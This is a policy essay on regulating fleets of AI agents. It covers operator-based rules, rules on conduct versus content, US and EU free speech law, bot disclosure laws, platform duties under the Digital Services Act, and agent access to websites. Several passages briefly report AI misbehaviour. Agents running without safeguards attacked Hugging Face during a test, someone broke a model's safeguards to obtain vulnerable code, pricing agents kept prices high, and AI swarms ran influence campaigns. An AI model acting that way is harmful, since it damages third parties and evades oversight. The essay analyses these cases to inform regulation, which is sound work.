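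The program would need to see both agents' records to protect the bank's barrier between advisers and traders. The bank can arrange this because it runs both agents, but two separate companies would have to share their logs, which may contain trade secrets and customers' personal data. An interaction-based rule is therefore harder to apply when the agents belong to unrelated operators than when one operator runs them all.

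### A model rule

A workable rule could combine several of these ideas. The figures below are only illustrative.

1. An operator's agents are all those it can both instruct and stop, including any that its agents start, whichever companies or accounts they use. A company that only supplies the model or the computers is not the operator.
2. The operator has duties if its agents together can spend more than $10,000 a day, post publicly from more than ten accounts, or read one another's output while running without the model provider's usual safeguards.
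3. The operator must then register a contact, record what each agent does, be able to stop all of them at once, and test together any agents that can read one another's output. The duties to keep records and to be able to stop the agents also apply during tests.
4. Dividing agents among companies, accounts or people to avoid these duties is an offence.

Applying this rule would not require counting agents. An operator with one program and a thousand social media accounts would have duties, while someone whose research request started 100 sub-agents would not, as long as those agents kept their safeguards and did little beyond reading. The limit on accounts would also not restrict a thousand programs that shared one account. That seems acceptable because readers would see all the posts coming from a single account, though the platform might still have to limit how often it posted.

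The rule would partly solve the splitting problem. If one owner's 11 companies each let their agents spend $9,900 a day, the regulator would treat the owner as spending $108,900. The regulator would still have to find that owner. Banks would help when agents spend money, since they already have to check who their customers are, but they could do little to identify the owner of ten free social media accounts.

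Anthropic's DNA search would fall outside the rule if the agents kept their safeguards and bought nothing. If the search required looser safeguards, as biology research sometimes does, the company would have to register and test the agents together. That requirement seems reasonable because the search could also turn up dangerous sequences. The rule would cover the two models that wrote vulnerable code if one operator let them exchange work, because someone had broken the weaker model's safeguards.

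The rule would also have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since they ran without the usual safeguards and read one another's messages. Because the rule depends on what agents *can* read, OpenAI could not have avoided it by arguing that it had meant to isolate them, although the company might not have realised beforehand that it had any duties. Joint testing would not have prevented the attack, which began during a test, but reliable records and a way to stop every agent could have limited the damage.

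The rule has no exemption for operators who have a person approve each action. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a fleet can generate more requests than people can meaningfully review. Someone who had to approve 1,000 purchases in an eight-hour day would have about 29 seconds for each. With an exemption, an operator could use such a reviewer mainly to avoid the rule.

The rule would impose duties on some harmless operators. A large retailer's buying agents could easily spend $10,000 a day, and an airline might run customer service accounts in 12 languages. A careful company would already do most of what the rule requires. The case for imposing duties is weaker for a hobbyist who has two unrestricted models write a novel together on a home computer. Lawmakers could exempt agents without internet access, since a regulator would be unlikely to find them anyway. The limit on accounts would also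 need to survive a free speech challenge.

Harm between different operators' agents is a larger gap. The rule would not apply to two rival shops whose pricing agents learned to keep prices high, unless one of them met a trigger for another reason. The supplier, broker and bank involved in the baker's failed loan application could all comply and still lose the note about the disputed invoice. The rule would also not cover the bank's advisory and trading agents if they kept their usual safeguards and spent little, even though they have the same operator. Extending the rule to every such exchange would cover most companies that use more than one agent, so a specific ban on passing deal information would probably work better for banks. For agents with different operators, someone who can see both sides, such as the company running the marketplace where they meet, would have to look for the harm.

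## Should rules look at content or at numbers and conduct?

Governments could regulate numbers and conduct, for example by imposing a duty on anyone who posts from more than ten accounts, whatever those accounts say. They could instead forbid particular kinds of content, such as forged documents or false statements about where to vote. The case for regulating conduct is strongest for influence campaigns, in which one operator pretends to be many people.

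### The argument for rules on conduct

The argument has four premises:

1. An operator can run a campaign in which every message is lawful and true.
2. The campaign still does harm, because it makes one voice look like many independent ones.
3. Rules on content judge each message by what it says, so they miss this harm.
4. Rules on conduct can reach it without giving any official the power to decide what is true.

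A campaign can mislead people even if every post is true. An operator's accounts could each link to a different accurate report of someone who fell ill after a vaccination and never mention the millions who didn't, giving readers a badly wrong overall picture. Real campaigns often contain lies, which is a reason to doubt that all-true campaigns matter much. For example, a persona that writes "As a nurse, I see this every day" makes a false statement if there is no nurse, even if the rest of the post is accurate. But an operator can avoid that lie by leaving out the biography.

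The claim about harm is easier to dispute. If 60% of a town wants a new bypass, 5,000 fake accounts in favour may give readers a roughly correct idea of local opinion. The effect may also be small, since researchers detected no change in opinion from Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter. But readers can't tell whether fake accounts reflect real opinion, and an operator has most to gain when they don't. Doubt about the size of the effect is a better argument for light duties than for no rule.

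Content rules can also catch some false crowds. Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned reviews by customers who don't exist, even if the product is as good as the review says. The rule works because every review implies that a customer wrote it. A political post implies much less about who wrote it or why, since people share slogans, copy friends and write under pseudonyms. A court would therefore struggle to say what a reader was entitled to assume from any one post.

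Finally, a rule on conduct doesn't require officials to decide what is true, but they must still decide whether accounts are independent. An official who can't punish critics for lying could instead investigate them as a suspected network. Investigators often find networks by looking for similar messages, so they would still be examining what people say. Still, common control is a narrower question than truth. No record can settle whether taxes are too high, but payment records and server logs can show that one person ran 5,000 accounts.

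### Four cases

Suppose a country is choosing among four rules. A content rule bans forged documents and false statements of fact on public matters. A disclosure rule requires AI agents to identify themselves as AI. A count-based rule requires anyone with more than 100 agents or accounts to register. An interaction-based rule requires operators to register and keep records when their agents act together on the same audience or read one another's output.

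| Case | Content rule | Disclosure rule | Count-based rule | Interaction-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator with 5,000 accounts that post varied true statements | No effect | Labels each account, but need not link them | Applies | Applies |
| 5,000 citizens whose own assistants write similar comments on a draft law | No effect | Labels comments that real people endorse | No effect | No effect, unless similarity counts as coordination |
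| One agent that posts one forged document | Applies | Labels the document as AI-made, not as false | No effect | No effect |
| A company's large research fleet that publishes nothing | No effect | No effect | Applies if it counts agents, but not if it counts accounts | Applies if the agents read one another's output |

Only the count-based and interaction-based rules cover the operator with 5,000 accounts, and a regulator can enforce them only if it can find that operator. Registration alone wouldn't help readers, because few would look at the register. The accounts would have to name their common operator, or the platform would have to show that they share one.

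The citizens are the most important case for a rule to get right. Copies of one model tend to give the same answer, so the citizens' comments may look much alike, but each comes from a person who holds the view and chose to send it. A regulator who searched for similar wording would flag these people and miss the operator whose posts varied.

Officials have reason to worry about fake comments. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million, mostly in the names of people who hadn't agreed, and a 19-year-old student used software to send 7.7 million under invented names. An agency can look for this kind of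 fraud without judging what the comments say, by writing to a sample of the supposed senders and asking whether they sent them.

A test of common control can also be too broad. If it covered everyone who acts under an agreement, as the rule for futures traders does, a careless regulator could treat 5,000 members of an environmental group as one operator because they all answered the group's appeal for comments.

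The case becomes harder if the company behind the assistants opposes the draft law and secretly instructs them to argue against it. The comments might read exactly as before, and each citizen might still press "send". But the company would now be coordinating the comments, and a regulator could discover this only by examining the company's instructions.

Rules on conduct can't fully replace rules on content, because one convincing forged memo, posted once on the eve of an election, could do more damage than thousands of accounts. A label wouldn't help much, since a forger is unlikely to add one and many AI-written documents are accurate. The content rule does require someone to decide what is true, but courts already do this in fraud and defamation cases. It is also much easier to decide whether a minister signed a memo than whether the minister's policy works.

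The research fleet has no readers to deceive, and a rule that counts accounts would not cover it. The interaction-based rule might still reasonably cover it, because OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026 that a fleet can do harm without addressing the public.

### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment restricts American governments but not private platforms. Courts apply their strictest test to laws that regulate speech based on its content. The government must show that such a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses.

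Neutral limits on the time, place or manner of speech face an easier test. According to *Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019), such a law must not depend on content, must be narrowly tailored to a significant interest, and must leave people ample other ways to communicate. On this basis, the Supreme Court let New York control the volume of concerts in Central Park. But a law that singles out a subject is not neutral, even if it treats every opinion on that subject alike. The Court's example was a law that banned loudspeaker trucks only for political speech. Limiting everyone to ten accounts would therefore be easier to defend than limiting political accounts.

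A neutrally worded rule may still be struck down, because the Supreme Court has treated some limits on quantity as limits on speech. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), it struck down a $1,000 cap on what a person could independently spend to support or oppose a candidate. It held that such a cap "necessarily reduces the quantity of expression". The Court distinguished this from a limit on a loudspeaker's volume, which restricts how someone uses the loudspeaker but not how much. It also held that a government may not restrict some people's speech to give others' speech relatively more influence. In 1993, a federal appeals court also struck down a Virginia county's limit of two yard signs per home.

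Unlike these, a limit on accounts would still let the operator post as often as it liked, to as many readers as it could reach, from ten accounts. It would lose only the ability to look like 5,000 people. A limit on posts would be much harder to defend, and so would any limit that a government justified as a way to stop loud voices from drowning out quiet ones. Preventing deception is a safer justification, but a court might still ask why the government didn't make the accounts name their operator instead, since *Buckley* upheld rules that made campaigns disclose their donors.

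The federal ban on robocalls may be the closest precedent for a rule on automated speech. In 1991, Congress banned most automated calls to mobile phones without the recipient's consent, and in 2015 it exempted calls to collect government debts. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that the exemption made the law depend on content, so it removed the exemption and left the ban in force. Lawmakers who limited the number of accounts would risk a similar ruling each time they exempted a kind of message they considered worthy. The precedent gives them limited support, though, because phone calls interrupt people in a way that posts don't.

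Courts haven't settled whether AI output is protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's words as speech at an early stage of the case, and the parties agreed to settle before a higher court could rule. Also in 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-altered election content for violating the First Amendment.

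The two rulings are compatible, since people had chosen to post the election content and nobody had chosen the chatbot's words. An operator who directs 5,000 accounts resembles those people and could claim the same protection. The claim would be weaker if agents began to post together without instructions, although readers might argue for their own right to receive the posts.

### Can a law make bots identify themselves?

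Lamo and Calo argue that a disclosure law also raises these problems, even though it forbids no message, because it forces speakers to say something they would have left out. Courts accept this fairly readily in advertising, where a required statement need only be reasonably related to preventing deception, but they are more demanding elsewhere.

A law that covers every bot is content-neutral but too broad. It would apply, for example, to @MagicRealismBot, an account that posted story ideas and left readers unsure whether a person was behind it, which was part of the art. A law that covers only advertising and elections fits its purpose better, but because it depends on the subject of the speech, it doesn't qualify for the easier test for rules on manner. Lamo and Calo still prefer the narrow kind, with a separate justification for each type of bot.

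Lamo and Calo also worry that enforcement could expose anonymous speakers, whose speech the Supreme Court has protected since it struck down a ban on unsigned handbills in *Talley v. California* (1960). If a politician reports an eccentric critic's account as an unlabelled bot, a human critic may have to reveal their name to prove they are human. In 2019, a short conversation would usually have shown whether an account was human, but Lamo and Calo expected this to become harder as bots improved, and today's agents can easily keep up such a conversation. Their proposed remedies include a way for people to prove they are human without revealing who they are, and penalties for using false reports to silence someone.

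A limit on the number of accounts makes this problem worse, because the critic may have to show that the person who writes their posts doesn't also write the posts of 20 other critics. Under a bot law, the critic has to show only that a person writes the posts.

Labels could also make censorship easier. Once every bot is labelled, a platform or foreign government can block them all with a single filter, including those that publish useful criticism. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* warns that careless labelling rules could cause lawful human speech to be removed and silence less powerful communities. It suggests California's bot law as a possible template because the law is narrow.

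That law, in force since 2019, is narrow indeed. California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* applies only when someone uses a bot to communicate online with a person in California and

- intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity,
- does so in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication, and
- wants to encourage a sale or influence a vote in an election.

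Anyone who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable under this section. Someone could therefore post a forged document through a labelled bot without breaking this law, though they might break others. Because the law applies only to someone who deceives people about content, it probably doesn't reach 5,000 accounts that post only true statements, even during an election. It also wouldn't cover comments on a draft law, since people don't vote on a draft law in an election.

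Legislators have tried to go further. A bill to update the law for generative AI, AB 410, passed the California Assembly by 77 votes to 2 in June 2025, but a Senate committee held it back that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). In September 2026, the governor signed a narrower bill on customer service (GovBuddy, *AB 1609*, 2026). Businesses with annual revenue above $500 million may not present a chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is a chatbot if a reasonable customer would probably be misled. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Prosecutors don't have to prove intent to deceive.

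This fits Lamo and Calo's advice to begin with commercial bots. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review, similarly recommends widening the commercial part of the 2018 law so that the law does not have to single out political content, and argues that lawmakers should go beyond transparency.

### Disclosure under the AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers far more than California's law. Its duties don't depend on an intent to deceive or on whether a message is true. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply them to social media bots and to agents that make bookings, negotiate or buy things. Providers must design an agent to tell people that it is AI and on whose behalf it acts. If a provider can't predict whether an agent will deal with people, the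 agent must identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

Disclosing who is behind an agent does more to expose a false crowd than disclosing that the agent is AI. If 5,000 accounts all name the same company, readers can see that the accounts aren't independent. But Article 50 requires only that people learn they are dealing with AI, and the guidelines aren't binding, so a court might not enforce what they add. An operator could also act through a front organisation with a reassuring name.

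Deployers have separate duties to label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. Text needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance, including its facts, and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. A spelling check doesn't count as review. The operator with 5,000 accounts could use this exception only by having people review every post and by publicly identifying the responsible editor, which would defeat the purpose of disguising the accounts.

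The other cases depend on details that readers might never notice. A forged memo posted as plain text is not a deepfake, because the Act's definition covers only images, audio and video, but a realistic picture of the same memo could be one. People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to label what they publish, so the 5,000 citizens have no duties as deployers. If a citizen's assistant writes to an official directly, its provider must have designed it to identify itself as AI, but the official need not be told if the citizen reviews the same words and sends them. The research fleet requires almost no disclosure, because the guidelines exclude exchanges between machines whose output no person is meant to see.

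The personal exemption leaves a gap. The European Commission applies it even to individuals who post deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity. A volunteer who ran hundreds of accounts as a hobby might therefore have none of a deployer's duties, although the company that supplied the agent would still have its own duties.

Nugteren points out that people who learn they are dealing with AI may still not learn that several agents shaped the answer, or that one agent altered what another had written. Nugteren wants providers to disclose this too. For an influence campaign, the equivalent would be a label showing how many accounts the operator runs.

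### What a label changes

A good label lets readers count what look like 5,000 opinions as one. A labelling duty also makes prosecutors' work simpler, because they can act against an unlabelled bot without proving that anything it wrote was false.

But a label may not remove the social pressure that Song and colleagues found, because their participants already knew that the agents were AI. They could presumably also guess that one research team had set up all the agents, so naming a common operator might not help either. Younger participants were more susceptible, which suggests that a label may protect younger readers less.

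The wording of a disclosure could even help the persuader. Song and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that agents could reduce resistance by opening with a line such as "You might not agree, and that's okay". An operator could easily add such a line to a required disclosure.

Some harms don't depend on what readers believe. Lamo and Calo point out that labelled bots can still push a topic onto a list of trends or flood a discussion. If 5,000 labelled accounts each post four times a day under a hashtag that people use 1,000 times a day, people will write fewer than 5% of the posts. Readers may know which posts come from bots and still be unable to find the ones written by people. Only a limit on posting, or software that leaves labelled posts out of the count, would help.

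Labels can also mislead readers when some bots don't have them. In experiments published in 2020, Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings. If only honest operators label their agents, readers may similarly come to treat every unlabelled account as a person.

### The European test of proportionality

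Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, any restriction on expression must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be "necessary in a democratic society". The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights sets a similar standard. In practice, European judges ask whether the rule serves its aim, whether a milder rule would do, and whether the burden is reasonable given the benefit. They don't begin by deciding whether the rule depends on content.

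A limit on quantity can still fail this test. In *Bowman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights found that a £5 limit on what outsiders could spend to inform voters about candidates went too far. But in *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), it voted nine to eight to uphold a ban on paid political advertising on television and radio. The British government had argued that the ban would stop wealthy groups from distorting public debate, which is close to the aim that the US Supreme Court rejected in *Buckley*.

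In 2021, the same court also ruled against Austria because its courts had ordered a newspaper to identify anonymous commenters without properly weighing the commenters' interest in anonymity. A regulator who wanted to know whether one person ran 5,000 accounts would need more than a suspicion based on similar posts.

A European government could therefore defend an account limit as protection for public debate, but it would have to explain why requiring the accounts to show their operator's name wasn't enough. Song and colleagues' results would help, but their experiment was small and didn't compare people who saw a label with people who didn't, so it only weakly supports a ban. Requiring the 5,000 citizens to label comments they had read and agreed with would be even harder to justify, because they had deceived nobody.

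## What should platforms have to do?

A regulator who suspects that one person runs 5,000 accounts usually has to start with the platform, because it holds the login records and can suspend the accounts. EU law already requires the largest platforms to look for such networks, while US law mostly lets companies decide whether to look.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission has designated about 25 of them (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). It added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT counts as a search engine because the act has no category for AI services.

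Article 34 of the act (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022) requires these companies to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Harm to elections and public debate is one such risk. The companies must also analyse how deliberate manipulation adds to it, including "inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service", which covers fake accounts and bots regardless of what they post.

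Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks a company has found. The text published by the Council of the European Union suggests options such as redesigning features, changing the system that recommends posts, and improving detection, but it sets no limit on accounts. An outside auditor paid by the company checks compliance every year. A company that gets a bad report has a month to respond, and it may reject the auditor's recommendations if it explains why. Companies must publish the results, but *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the documents as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Scott and Jahangir built an AI search tool to help people read them.

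Article 40 lets outsiders check the companies' claims. Regulators can demand the data they need, and researchers can apply to a national regulator for internal data. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interests at stake, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. A platform can ask for changes to a request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. Internal data is especially useful for studying coordinated accounts, because posts don't show whether accounts share a device or login address.

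Platforms have been slow to give researchers access to their data. The European Commission has issued preliminary findings against four of them over this, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for the same reason. In July 2026, it accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026). Researchers may therefore get proper access to X's data in January 2027, more than three years after the duty to provide it began to apply to X.

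### The Romanian election

The best-known test of these duties began in November 2024, when Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, won the first round of Romania's presidential election after a surge on TikTok. Romania's intelligence service reported that about 25,000 TikTok accounts had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them were created in 2016 and had barely posted before those two weeks. The government declassified documents alleging that Moscow had organised the campaign, and the top court annulled the result (ABC News, *EU investigates TikTok over Romanian presidential election safeguards*).

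The European Commission ordered TikTok to preserve its election data and opened formal proceedings on 17 December, according to Reuters' *EU opens investigation into TikTok over election interference* (2024). SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) reports that the proceedings cover whether coordinated fake accounts or automated tools could manipulate TikTok's recommendations, as well as its policy on political advertising and paid political content.

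It is still unclear who ran which campaigns. The Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberals, a mainstream rival party, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu. TikTok says it removed six covert networks aimed at Romanians in 2024, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). We can't judge from that number whether TikTok did enough, because nobody outside the company knows how many networks it missed.

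In October 2026, almost 22 months after opening the case, the Commission was still asking TikTok for information (Costache, 2026, *Comisia Europeană continuă ancheta împotriva TikTok după alegerile prezidențiale din noiembrie 2024*). Romania had already held its new election in May 2025. Two Romanian members of the European Parliament called the pace "unacceptably slow" (Romania Insider, 2026, *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections*). TikTok could face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission's November 2026 accusation over TikTok's "rabbit hole" effect is a separate matter (Sîrbu, 2026, *UE acuză TikTok că încalcă regulile europene cu efectul „vizuină de iepure”*).

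A company facing such a large fine needs time to answer the charges, so some delay is fair. But a fine that comes years later can't protect that election. Two days after the first round, 21 Romanian civil society groups criticised the Commission, the national regulator and TikTok for doing too little during the campaign. The DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (2024) called it premature to say the act had failed, and noted that nobody knows whether stronger measures would have changed the result.

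### American platforms' own policies

No US federal law requires platforms to look for coordinated accounts, so companies act under their own rules. Facebook popularised the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" in 2018. Its parent company, Meta, applies it to groups of accounts that rely on fake identities and work together to manipulate public debate, regardless of what they post. In early 2025, Meta removed 658 Facebook accounts in a network that targeted Romanians and was also active on TikTok, X and YouTube. Meta said most of the network's comments had received no response from real users.

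Meta thus published an account of one Romanian network while the EU's case was still at an early stage. But a company can abandon a voluntary policy at any time. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers relied on, in 2024. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) argues that these changes have left a growing gap between the demand for independent evidence and the data available.

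### Six proposed duties

Researchers have proposed several further duties. Schroeder and colleagues, who suggest most of them, want to make campaigns more expensive to run and more likely to be discovered, but don't expect to stop every one.

The first is Song and colleagues' limit on bots. Schroeder and colleagues don't suggest a limit, but they would consider regular identity checks and a small subscription fee. At $1 a month for each account, a campaign with 5,000 accounts would pay $5,000 a month. A government could easily afford that, but some poor users could not afford even the $1. Facebook already allows only one personal account per person. Even so, Meta removed about a billion fake accounts in the first three months of 2025 and estimated that 3% of Facebook's roughly three billion monthly users, or about 90 million accounts, were still fake. A legal limit would therefore add little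 unless platforms got better at working out who owns each account.

Schroeder and colleagues' main proposal is that platforms use software to continuously scan live activity for patterns that independent users would be unlikely to produce. Outside auditors would check how platforms used the software. Platforms would also have to disclose promptly when they flagged an account, and let the owner contest the decision. Schroeder and colleagues want the law to require this because platforms profit from fake engagement. In the EU, such a law would have to respect Article 8 of the DSA, which forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor what users post. Software that analyzes only timing and links between accounts might be acceptable, but a court would have to decide.

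They would also test the detectors with simulated attacks. Researchers would build a copy of a platform's network and recommendation system, fill it with AI agents, some of which would run an influence campaign, and see which accounts the detectors missed. In one version of their article, Schroeder and colleagues called for such a test before each election. Germany's regulator and the European Commission took platforms through an exercise before the German election of February 2025, but discussing scenarios can't show what a detector would miss. In simulations, agents that play ordinary users may be a poor substitute for real people, because copies of a model tend to behave alike.

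Users could also switch on an "AI shield", which would label posts that probably came from a coordinated group of agents and let the user hide them. Wrongly labelling a post would do less harm than wrongly removing it, because the post would stay up for everyone else. But people who left the shield off would get no protection. The shields would also pool users' reports to give early warnings, and Schroeder and colleagues concede that an operator's agents could abuse this by reporting genuine opponents.

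The fifth duty is to stop paying for fake engagement. Platforms would pay nothing for content spread by malicious swarms, ignore fake engagement when they rank posts or share revenue, and publish audited figures on bot traffic. Suppose a platform pays $1 per 1,000 views, and bots account for nine million of a video's ten million views. The video's owner would earn $1,000 instead of $10,000. The duty would deter people who run fake accounts for money, but not a government that wants to influence an election.

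Schroeder and colleagues also want to disrupt the companies that sell fake engagement. TikTok said in December 2024 that a network of more than 27,000 accounts had used such a seller to promote Georgescu and a nationalist party. The US rule against fake reviews also bans the sale of fake followers, but only for commercial purposes.

Finally, an international observatory would collect evidence from many platforms. One version of the article proposed a UN-backed body that would certify and rank incidents. A later version describes a looser network of universities, charities and international bodies, which would publish verified reports and leave penalties to national regulators. The looser network would be easier to set up and would help with campaigns like the Romanian one that Meta found, which left only part of the evidence on each platform. But platforms could refuse to share data unless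 a law like Article 40 required them to.

Of these duties, audited monitoring and an end to payments seem the best places to start, because both would also work against fake accounts run by people. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence campaigns at scale. They expect campaigns that combine people and AI to come first.

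### Platforms built for agents

Moltbook, a social network designed for AI agents to post while people watched, opened in January 2026 and claimed 1.5 million agents within days. The security company Wiz then found that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone, and that only about 17,000 people owned those agents, an average of 88 each. Owners could register as many agents as they liked. One of Wiz's researchers said he had created 500,000 accounts with a single agent, which would be a third of the total.

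Moltbook also didn't check whether an "agent" was AI, so a person could post as one with a simple command. Nobody knows exactly how many did. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li looked for signs of human involvement in the timing of posts, since agents left alone checked the site at regular intervals. Li could not trace any of six widely spread episodes, such as agents appearing to found a religion, to an agent that was clearly acting alone. Four accounts had written about 32% of all comments, but their share fell to 0.5% after Moltbook intervened.

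The company that runs such a site can see who registered each agent, what it posts and when, but not the instructions an owner gives an agent or whether the owner wrote a post personally. The company can limit registrations, slow down posting or close an account. Moltbook could have published the number of owners beside the number of agents, which would have corrected much of the public's impression with almost no effort. It should also have protected the agents' login keys, since anyone who found them in the open database could take over an agent.

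The DSA would have required little of this. Moltbook's 17,000 owners were far below the threshold of 45 million users, and the act lets a platform leave bots out of its count where it can identify them. The act also exempts small companies from several other duties, including running a complaints system. A site where ten million agents traded messages that no person read could stay below the threshold indefinitely. A law for such sites would need a different trigger, such as the number of agents that can both read one another's posts and act on outside systems.

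### Marketplaces and cloud hosts

Other companies also host agents, but they see different things.

| Host | What it can see | What it can stop | A suitable duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social network | Accounts, posts and logins | Posts, accounts and recommendations | Look for coordinated accounts |
| Marketplace | Offers and deals on both sides | Trades and membership | Look for matching prices and sudden surges |
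| Cloud host | Customers, computing use and network traffic | Machines and network access | Keep logs and act on credible reports |

There is a strong case for giving marketplaces new duties. If two sellers' agents learn to keep prices high, both sellers may fail to notice, but the marketplace has both price histories. The DSA already makes marketplaces collect sellers' contact and payment details before they can sell to consumers, and lawmakers could extend this to anyone who sends an agent to trade. However, a marketplace that takes a 10% commission earns more when prices rise, as long as sales hold up, so it would need an outside auditor for the same reason that a social network does.

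It makes more sense to require cloud companies to act when someone reports a problem than to make them monitor what their customers' agents say to each other. Monitoring would require inspecting customers' private data, which would be a serious intrusion, and encryption would often prevent it. The DSA already requires hosting services to act on reports of illegal content and to tell the police if they learn of a crime that threatens someone's life. A similar rule could require a cloud host to find out quickly which customer's machines were attacking someone, warn that customer and cut the machines off if the attack continued. Such a warning might have helped OpenAI recognise its own agents sooner in July 2026.

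### Removing real movements

Any duty to find coordinated accounts gives platforms a reason to remove too many accounts. Real movements also post in bursts and repeat slogans, and Schroeder and colleagues expect operators to train their agents to imitate those movements.

A fake account can also be part of a real movement. In July 2018, Facebook removed a network of fake accounts and pages, one of which had helped set up an event page for a protest against white nationalists in Washington. Five genuine groups had joined as organisers, and more than 600 people had said they would attend. Facebook deleted the event page, and the genuine organisers complained that it had treated their protest as fake. Facebook could have removed the fake organiser and left the others in charge.

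Under the DSA, a platform must usually explain why it suspended an account, and the owner then has at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform can't leave the decision on the complaint to software alone. The owner can also go to an independent dispute body, which normally has 90 days to decide but can't bind the platform. The two rounds of Romania's presidential election were scheduled two weeks apart, so a campaigner suspended the day after the first round could have waited for a decision until 11 weeks after the second. Before an election, it would be safer to label suspicious accounts or stop recommending them, and to suspend them only on strong evidence of common control.

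These duties also give private companies more power to decide who counts as a genuine participant in public debate. Schroeder and colleagues suspect that platforms would aim for the level of manipulation that keeps engagement high without driving users away. They also warn that a government could use badly designed rules to punish platforms it disliked. The researchers propose enforcing the duties partly by shutting noncompliant platforms out of advertising markets and app stores, but someone would still have to judge compliance, so the political risk would remain.

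### When platforms shut out useful agents

Platforms can also use their control over automated activity to exclude agents that serve their users. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an agent that can shop on Amazon through a customer's own account. Amazon argued that the agent concealed its identity and accessed the site without permission. Perplexity replied that the agent acted with the customer's authority. A federal court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, but in March 2026 another order temporarily allowed the agent back on Amazon.

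In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), Pattison, Boulos and colleagues read the injunction as a step towards requiring permission from both the user and the platform. That would let a platform veto any agent. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, so it has a commercial reason to keep rivals out as well as a legitimate interest in security.

Pattison and colleagues argue that people who may use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead. In return, the agent should identify itself and show that someone authorised it, and the platform should disclose what it blocks. Their principle of *proportional restriction* would let a platform limit agents only if the limit

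1. is likely to reduce a concrete risk;
2. is necessary, because no milder measure would achieve the same aim;
3. does not cost more than it is worth.

A platform can justify limiting users' agents because of server load, fraud, privacy or safety, but not to protect its own agent from competition. Pattison and colleagues doubt that protecting advertising revenue is a sufficient reason either. They compare agents to ad blockers, which users can legally install. The comparison is imperfect, because a site loses more if every visitor sends an agent than if some visitors block its ads.

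### A site full of polite agents

The principle is hardest to apply when every agent behaves well. A volunteer-run website about hiking trails might get 10,000 visitors a day, who open five pages each, and have a server that can deliver 200,000 pages a day. Suppose half the visitors then start sending agents, which identify themselves and break no rules. Pattison and colleagues report hearing from platforms that an agent can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. At that rate, each agent would open 100 pages, and the daily total would rise from 50,000 pages to 525,000, which would crash the site.

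A ban on agents would solve the problem, but it would fail the second condition because a milder limit would work. After serving its 5,000 human visitors, the site can serve another 175,000 pages, or 35 for each agent, which is seven times what a person reads. Before limiting agents, the site should also check for other bots. Pattison and colleagues cite an estimate that programs collecting training data produced up to 32 times as much traffic as users' agents in 2025, and their principles would let a site block those programs.

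Human attention is harder to ration. Suppose each agent also sends one correction to the trail descriptions per day, and the volunteers can check 300 a day. To stay within that limit, each agent could send only one every 17 days, which is too slow for a warning that a bridge has washed away. The site could require users to confirm each correction personally. If there were still too many, it could reasonably close the form to agents but let them keep reading the site. Wikipedia's volunteers faced a small version of this problem in March 2026, when an agent called TomWikiAssist began writing and editing articles. They banned it, and Pattison and colleagues consider the ban compatible with their own principles.

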